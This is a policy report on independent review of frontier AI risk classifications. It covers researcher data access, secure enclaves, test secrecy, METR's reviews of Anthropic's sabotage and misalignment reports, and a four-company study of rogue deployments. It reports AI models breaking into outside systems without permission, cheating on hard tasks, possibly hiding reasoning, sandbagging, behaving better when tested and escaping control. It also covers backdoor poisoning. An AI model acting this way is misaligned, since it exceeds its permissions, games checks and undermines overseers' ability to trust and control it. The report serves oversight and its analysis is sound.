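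Courts can order AI developers to disclose user conversations despite privacy objections. In their copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but the court ordered it to produce the conversations with identifying details removed and under a protective order. The publishers could ask a judge to compel disclosure because they were suing OpenAI, but a researcher who only wants to check a risk classification can't.

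### The EU's vetted-researcher scheme

Social media researchers had the same problem, and the EU gave them a legal right to data through the Digital Services Act. Klinger, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, recalls that they used to depend on companies that opened their data voluntarily and temporarily, or on colleagues who could scrape websites. The right now applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data under Article 40(12), but only vetted researchers can request non-public data under Article 40(4).

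A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers. Most of the companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must need the data they ask for, use them to study systemic risks in the EU, and publish the results free of charge.

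Under the DSA, a company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The company must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, so it can't automatically refuse a request by citing secrecy.

So far the scheme has produced very little. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* reports that in 2024, before the detailed rules existed, researchers sent 27 test requests across all the member states and obtained no meaningful data. One authority said that a request in a foreign language was inadmissible. The full procedure opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access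 Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said on 20 May that nobody had yet obtained data. Weller said in mid-September that the coordinators still hadn't approved any applications.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) contradict Weller's account. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they wrote in September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch itself said only that it had requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a search, so Weller's account is probably right.

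Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their application for TikTok data was refused. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted data including reports of posts and internal moderation guidelines to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, they learned that they had failed on five of seven points. They had not proved that they were eligible researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and only later learned that its opinion was not binding.

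The team blames itself for part of this. It prepared the application like a request for a research grant, but the application was a legal procedure that needed the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. It also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Some early refusals were therefore to be expected, and strict checks are reasonable for data this sensitive. But few researchers can bring together all these specialists, and each platform needs a separate application. Even if an application succeeds, peer reviewers may be unable to see the data on which a paper depends.

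The Commission has been more forceful about public data. It fined X €120 million in a decision that also found X's eligibility rules for researchers too restrictive, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

### Why the scheme doesn't automatically cover AI models

The DSA applies to services with many users, regardless of how dangerous their technology is. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), they include annual risk assessments, independent audits and access for vetted researchers.

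Researchers will be able to ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. It is less clear whether they can ask about conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this.

Even read broadly, the DSA would not give researchers access to much of what determines a risk classification. A model used only inside a company has no public users, and a developer that sells its model to other businesses may reach millions of people without running a large platform. A researcher could argue that hacking falls under the DSA's systemic risks, which include threats to public security. But the request would have to concern risks from ChatGPT as a service, while the tests that put GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Critical tier measured the model. The EU AI Act does regulate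 models, but it gives access to officials and has no equivalent right for independent researchers.

### Sending the test to the data

Structured access lets someone study data or a model without receiving a copy. In a typical arrangement:

1. The data holder describes the data and provides an artificial sample in the same format.
2. The researcher writes a test and tries it out on the sample.
3. A reviewer checks that the test won't extract secrets or personal details.
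4. The test runs on the real data, on a computer the researcher can't browse.
5. The reviewer checks the output and releases only the approved results.

Academics and Meta staff jointly designed studies around the 2020 US election, but only Meta's staff handled the raw data. One experiment followed more than 20,000 Facebook users for three months. Some saw posts in chronological order, while a control group kept the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The chronological group spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but their political attitudes did not differ measurably. The project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, considered the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during the study, so the comparison might not reflect ordinary conditions.

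An outside evaluation of an AI model often has to protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tried to do this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit. The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The model and the questions go into the enclave, both parties approve the code, and only the agreed results come out. The pilot, in which Anthropic also took part, successfully ran an evaluation, but it used a small public model as a stand-in. It is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a long test of a frontier model with tools.

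In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that could extract secret keys from modern enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so a neutral site would be safer.

An evaluator may also want proof that it has tested the right model. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if the weights do. The enclave can then confirm that the model inside matches the hash. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights to anyone, but it is slow. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported in 2024 that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 runs would take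 about ten days on one machine, and a long answer requires many runs.

Researchers sometimes need only totals, such as how many people ask a model about pathogens. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that uses Claude to sort conversations into topics and hides any topic with too few users. This protects privacy, but it can also hide the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as a plot by five people when the minimum is 50 users.

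Totals can also be wrong without anyone outside noticing. In 2020, Facebook gave researchers statistics on about 38 million web links, with random noise added so that nobody could identify a user. A year and a half later, it admitted that it had left out the roughly half of its American users whose political leanings it couldn't detect. An Italian researcher had found the mistake by comparing the figures with another Facebook report. The privacy method had worked properly, and the error came from the incomplete data it was applied to.

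### How much can a sample of training data show?

Suppose a developer says it has removed hazardous documents from its training data. An auditor may read a random sample on the developer's premises but not copy anything. If a share p of the documents is hazardous, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one in 10,000 documents is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of 30,000 contains at least one hazardous document is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or 95.0%. On average, such a sample contains three. If the auditor finds none, the true share is probably below one in 10,000.

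The result depends on the sample being random, the auditor recognising hazardous documents when it finds them, and the sampled data being the data used in training. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail for a collection of 10 million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous.

| Situation | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| Random sample, every hazardous document recognised | 95.0% |
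| Random sample, half of hazardous documents recognised | 77.7% |
| Random sample, one in five recognised | 45.1% |
| 30 whole batches of 1,000 documents, with all the hazardous ones in a single batch | 0.3% |
| Developer shows a cleaned copy of the data | 0% |

The auditor can compensate for a weak detector with a larger sample. If the detector recognises half of the hazardous documents, a sample of about 60,000 documents restores the 95% chance. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would produce about 300 false alarms in the original sample, and somebody would have to check them by hand.

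A larger sample doesn't help if the developer shows the auditor a cleaned copy of the training data. To prevent this, the developer can use a Merkle tree to compute a single hash of the whole collection and publish it before training. The auditor then chooses documents at random, and the developer proves that each one belongs to the collection. Even for a billion documents, each proof needs only about 30 further hashes. But the developer could also have trained the model on other data, so the auditor would still need reliable records of the training run.

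A limit of one in 10,000 may also be far too lenient. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. If a billion documents included 250 of these, a sample of 30,000 would have less than a 1% chance of containing any. Running an automated detector on the whole collection would be a better test, and structured access would let the auditor do this without being able to copy or read the rest.

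### Keeping tests secret from developers

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential. If they send the questions to a model through an ordinary account, the developer receives them too and may log them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. A developer could also contaminate a test unintentionally if the questions end up in its next training set.

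A leak is most dangerous in a test of safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 80% of attacks, and an evaluator has 100 of them. If the developer sees half and fixes only those, the filter will stop 90 of the 100 but will be barely better against new attacks. A leaked capability test more often makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model can repeat answers it has seen, as OpenAI feared with Astra's first set of browser flaws. But a developer that wanted a lower tier could train the model to fail the leaked questions.

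In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch kept some problems from OpenAI, which let it check whether a model did much worse on those.

Evaluators can keep test questions secret only until they use them, because the developer can then log them. They can write new questions for each model, which is expensive in biology, or get the developer to promise not to keep logs. A secure enclave, which would prevent the developer from reading the questions, would make that promise less important. The EU's rules on official evaluations let the Commission have logging switched off, but independent researchers can't require this.

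### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

A researcher who tests a model without permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Reid Southen, an artist, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney more than once after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts without a fair review. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

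The response has been mostly voluntary. In October 2024, US copyright officials refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from a law against bypassing digital locks. They said the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service. In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can choose to adopt.

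*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which California passed three months later, protects employees who report serious dangers but gives outside researchers no such protection. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours.

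Developers have a reason to hesitate, because someone seeking instructions for a weapon may look just like a researcher testing whether the model will give them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only researchers who follow established good practice, and would avoid creating a gap in liability. Researchers could also register before they start, but a developer that knows who is testing its model can treat those accounts differently. An independent body could keep the register instead and confirm a researcher's identity only when a developer is about to suspend the account.

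## What have independent reviews found that self-assessment missed?

Independent reviewers have so far found more fault with developers' reasoning than with their conclusions. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. But it also found misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and a route to harm that was missing from one report. In November it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold that the company believed they had not reached.

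A reviewer can agree that a risk is low and still think the developer hasn't shown it. Weak support matters even when the conclusion is right, because the developer may reuse the same reasoning for a more capable model, whose risk might not be low.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Reviewer on the conclusion | Reviewer on the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk very low, not fully negligible | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
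| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Agreed | Several parts weak |
| May 2026, automated research | Risk very low | Agreed, but because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Risk low | Tentatively agreed | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | Risk low, warning threshold not reached | Agreed on the risk, doubted the claim about the threshold | Relied on its own study of internal data |

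### The sabotage reports

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for duties it might later take on. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. More generally, they claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

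Besides the interviews and written answers mentioned earlier, METR received from Anthropic the unredacted report, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of the assumptions its review would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

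METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) divides Anthropic's case into 16 claims. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal by a sort of instinct, without writing down reasoning that Anthropic's tests could detect. METR thought this unlikely because of the model's limited abilities and METR's own experience with earlier models, so its confidence in the conclusion fell only slightly.

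Some of METR's smaller objections show what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic had cited how easily hidden instructions tricked Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then trust it with less. METR thought such a model might still do so to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

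An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some problems in the report and dealt with others in conversation, and a few of the 12 published issues were new. On METR's recommendation, the company also published more about how it had ruled out large differences in ability between its models, though it withheld the underlying figures. The review probably made the report better argued, but the risk rating did not change.

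In February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk in almost the same words, as very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed the original version of that assessment using outside research, its own tests and the non-public material described earlier. METR agreed with the rating but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

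METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised the report, and METR (2026) reviewed the 3 March revision separately, but it still advised readers to start with its review of the original.

The model's record was worse than either organisation seems to have known. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts that the company found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found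 nothing else as serious.

METR was still right that the public version had caused no major incident, but it based that reassurance on the part of the record that was easiest to see. The fourth incident is the clearest case here of outside scrutiny exposing something that self-assessment had missed. METR didn't find it, but Anthropic did because it had to collect records for somebody else.

### A conclusion without enough support

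Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report in May, with access to some non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported the claim.

Part of the support was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with answer options that were too coarse. If a hypothetical survey asked 15 randomly chosen employees and none thought the model could replace a researcher, up to 18% of all staff could still think so, because at that rate a sample of 15 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

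Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. In the invented survey, correcting this would raise the limit only from 18% to 19%, so the miscount matters less than the sample size. Still, a reader of the published report could not have found the error.

Even a large survey would only measure what employees believe. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

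METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of it, and that this might also be dangerous.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. That absence is better evidence than the lack of major incidents that had reassured METR in March, because a company would have trouble hiding that it had automated a whole field of research, whereas successful sabotage is easy to miss. But Anthropic did not have this later evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the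 reasoning behind the original decision was sound.

Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds the support inadequate after taking the expected changes into account.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news item on Webull, an online trading platform, Anthropic had seen its models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, though it thought these known behaviours were still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It believed its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose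 the more cautious label because the incidents had made it less certain.

The change therefore has more to do with greater doubt about the estimate than with a new one. The two labels may also differ little in meaning, since METR used "low" in the summary of its 2025 review and "very low" in the detailed conclusions.

Outside review contributed little directly to the new rating, which followed real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyses one of these, which British government testers had reported. METR had suspected in March that the alignment tests were missing misbehaviour, and the incidents gave this suspicion some support. But METR had based it on much milder cases and did not predict break-ins.

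The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is also more elaborate than the one from 2025. Anthropic now makes separate arguments about known misalignment, hidden misalignment that would affect everything a model does, and hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It gives four reasons to doubt that its models have the second kind, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. The report includes a review by Claude, but that review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

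METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

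Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The reason for a low rating matters, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, a 1% chance that it could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model has the same alignment and safeguards but a 20% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1%, twenty times higher. A company whose low rating depends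 on limited capability therefore has to expect that the rating will no longer hold once its models become more capable.

That protection has been shrinking. In 2025, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of independent work. By June 2026, the comparable reassurance from METR (2026) was that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The later statement rules out much less, though the two concern different kinds of work and so can't be used to measure a rate of progress.

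Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public also gave the October reviewers a lower opinion of its monitoring than public evidence alone would have. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, the redacted figures helped Anthropic's case by supporting the claim that the models covered did not differ dramatically in ability. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages would strengthen or weaken the developer's case, so it is useful when a reviewer who has seen them says which.

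### Had the models crossed a threshold?

The reviews of Anthropic's research section are the most relevant to risk classification, because a threshold can trigger duties even when the overall risk is low. In its August report, Anthropic updated the threshold for automated AI research and treated a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. The company said its models had not reached that point, but SiliconANGLE reports that it called itself "less confident" in this assessment.

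Outsiders could no longer settle the question with their own tests. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability. It could not set one, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days.

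METR then studied Anthropic using company data on how it trained its models and used its computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research.

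METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the early warning threshold. One METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, went further and wrote that they seemed to have crossed it.

The disagreement is narrow, and reasonable people could classify the models differently from the same data. METR's best estimate is almost exactly a doubling, so if it is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that progress had doubled is about even. The answer also depends on whether the whole speedup counts or only the part due to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.6 times as fast. And faster progress by October doesn't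 prove that the July models had crossed the threshold.

METR seems to have identified the right issue in May, when it warned that Anthropic was overlooking a large acceleration short of full automation. Within months, this was the main question. Anthropic later updated its threshold, but the order of events doesn't show that METR's criticism was the reason.

The public can't check the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it lists what it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

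In 2025, METR found Anthropic's redactions fairly small and reasonable. Later redactions may be reasonable too, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. But for this kind of risk, the evidence that best supports a classification is also what competitors would most like to have, so outsiders will often have to either trust the reviewer or suspend judgement.

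### What a review of four companies added

In its February and March 2026 exercise, METR investigated its own question instead of starting from a developer's argument. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what could be made public, and published a joint report in May.

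METR organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the report, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

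METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly resistant to shutdown. It expected this to change substantially within months.

This finding is compatible with the March review, in which METR accepted that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe, because a small rogue deployment that a company can find and stop is not a catastrophe. But somebody who read only the words "very low" would probably not have guessed that a group of agents might plausibly escape its developer's control. Even when accurate, a single overall rating leaves out this kind of information.

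Later events fit METR's finding only loosely. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and broke into the Medicare portal without permission, but OpenAI was running them, so they were not clearly rogue deployments in METR's sense.

METR's exercise covered only agents that companies use internally, so it did not assess how criminals might misuse a public product. It also left out indirect ways that agents might undermine human control, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. These probably include some threats that Anthropic covers in its own reports, such as models quietly doing poor work on safety research.

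Readers also can't use the report to rank the companies. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, and it acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

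### Advice on gpt-oss

Unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic, the outside reviewers of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, commented on the tests before the release. Once weights are public, a developer can't withdraw them or stop people from training the model further. OpenAI therefore trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy did not reach its High tier.

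METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11. These included 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, but only 2 of the other 10.

OpenAI adopted a recommendation to add a test in which the model looks for errors in laboratory protocols it could not have seen in training. It also updated an old virology test and explained more clearly what kind of attacker it had in mind. It declined to give the model several attempts at every task and count the best one, because it expected small gains at a high cost. The reviewers also wanted it to drop a test based on published protocols, but it kept the test.

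The advice did not move gpt-oss into a higher tier, but it may have affected later classifications. OpenAI used both kinds of protocol test on GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and Astra passed only the new kind. Two other tests also supported the High rating, so this result was not decisive. A reviewer can influence more classifications by improving a developer's tests than by commenting on a finished report, which usually affects only one.

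OpenAI itself counted the recommendations it had acted on, and decided what qualified as acting on one. Such a count also gives a clearer sentence the same weight as a new experiment. It would be more informative to know how much each change affected the results.

### How to tell whether a review made a classification more accurate

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating all five times. Its objections show that it wasn't simply approving everything, but its agreement alone can't establish how accurate the ratings were, because a reviewer who did approve everything would have the same record. Nobody knows the true level of risk, and a clean record is little evidence of it.

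The sample is also lopsided, because nearly all the detailed reviews concern one developer and come from one reviewer, METR, and the developers volunteered. A company that expects a bad review has less reason to ask for one, so these cases may make self-assessment look better than it is across the industry. They may also make independent review look better than it is, since METR had unusually cooperative developers and years of experience with their models.

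The best available evidence comes from objections that someone could later check. Anthropic's fourth break-in did happen, and the company's first search missed it. METR's warning about partial automation also held up, although METR itself judged how much research had sped up. The objections to Anthropic's arguments about hidden reasoning may be just as good, but nobody has found a way to confirm them.

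Developers and reviewers could produce much better evidence by forecasting events that happen more often than catastrophes. Before each review, both could write down the chance that, for instance, a model will enter an outside system without permission within six months, or that the next model will cross a given threshold. Suppose the developer gives 5% for each of 20 such events, the reviewer gives 20%, and four of them happen. A standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The developer scores

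(4 × 0.95² + 16 × 0.05²) / 20 = 0.1825,

and the reviewer scores

(4 × 0.80² + 16 × 0.20²) / 20 = 0.16.

A lower score is better, so the reviewer's forecasts were more accurate. If each event had a 5% chance, as the developer forecast, and the events were independent, the chance of four or more happening would be only about 1.6%. The developer would also forecast again after reading the review, to test whether it helped. If the second forecasts were more accurate than the first, the review probably improved the developer's judgement, though some of the gain might come from news in between.

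A third party could test the reviewer by inserting ten mistakes into a copy of a risk report, such as a miscounted survey answer or an unjustified step in the argument. If the reviewer finds seven of them along with 12 genuine problems, and genuine problems are about as hard to find as planted ones, the report contains about 17 genuine problems (12 divided by 0.7) and the reviewer has missed about five. Genuine problems are probably harder to find, though, because the most important ones are likely to be mistakes that nobody would think to plant.

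A developer could also send a randomly chosen half of its risk report's sections for outside review before publication. A year later, people who don't know which sections were reviewed would count the errors found in each by then. One report has too few sections for a firm result, so this would take several reports, but it would separate the effect of review from a developer's tendency to submit its strongest work for review.

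In May, METR made a forecast that could be scored, predicting that agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment would grow substantially within months. It also tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. If METR keeps the same definitions and publishes its expectations for each company's agents before it sees the new evidence, the second round could show how accurate a reviewer's judgement is.

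## Who should audit, and what keeps auditors independent?

The best auditor of an AI developer's risk classifications is probably a private specialist whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, and whose work a public body checks. The strongest evidence for this comes from pollution audits in India, where a similar reform made false reports much rarer. No frontier developer has such an arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access in late 2026, and at least two of the assessing organisations take no payment, but the companies still choose the assessors and decide what they may see.

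### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Expertise | Access | Speed | Independence | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Knows the company, may lack AI specialists | Potentially everything | Can work all year | Depends on the board | The board |
| Private auditor the developer chooses and pays | Can be very high | Whatever the contract allows | Quick to arrange | Weak, since the developer can replace it | The developer |
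| Private auditor under public supervision | High, with a minimum standard | Strong if the law guarantees it | Slow to set up, then fairly quick | Good if someone else assigns and pays the auditor | Auditors and their overseer |
| Government inspector | Hard to recruit | A legal right | Often slow | Free of the developer but not of politics | The state |

An internal audit department examines a company's controls and reports to the board, so it doesn't answer to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the department's possible work into three levels: testing models, inspecting the systems around them (such as access controls and logs), and reviewing how the company makes decisions. Tests of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. By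 the paper's figures, major releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of models would miss about two out of three.

For a risk classification, the review of decisions may be the most useful of these. An internal auditor could establish whether staff fixed a cut-off before they saw the scores, or whether a chief executive overruled the safety team. Outsiders would struggle to find out either. But the auditor still works for the company, and a founder-dominated board may ignore the findings. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. This makes it easier to restrict access to the most sensitive material and adds some credibility, but the public still has to trust the board.

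Government inspectors can't lose a contract by writing an unwelcome report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants and moves them after at most seven years so they don't become too close to the staff. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, which shows that companies can pay for inspections without choosing the inspector. But the NRC took decades to build its expertise, and the European Commission's AI safety unit is still small. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and want their own companies to stay ahead, so an inspector may face political pressure to approve a model.

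Private auditors can hire faster and pay better than governments, so most of the debate is about who should choose and pay the auditors. Accounting has the longest record to learn from on this question.

### When the client chooses the auditor

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that hid debts in partnerships until it collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other services. A partner who refused to approve the accounts would have risked losing both fees. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the audit to fail, but Congress thought the danger serious enough to ban auditors from selling many other services to their clients.

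The German payments company Wirecard failed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in bank accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank to confirm balances directly, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's own list of its internal models makes the same kind of mistake. Germany's financial regulator didn't protect investors either. It had banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who were investigating the company.

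### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to have an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year test of different rules. They studied 473 plants and chose about half of them at random for the new system, which had four features:

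1. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

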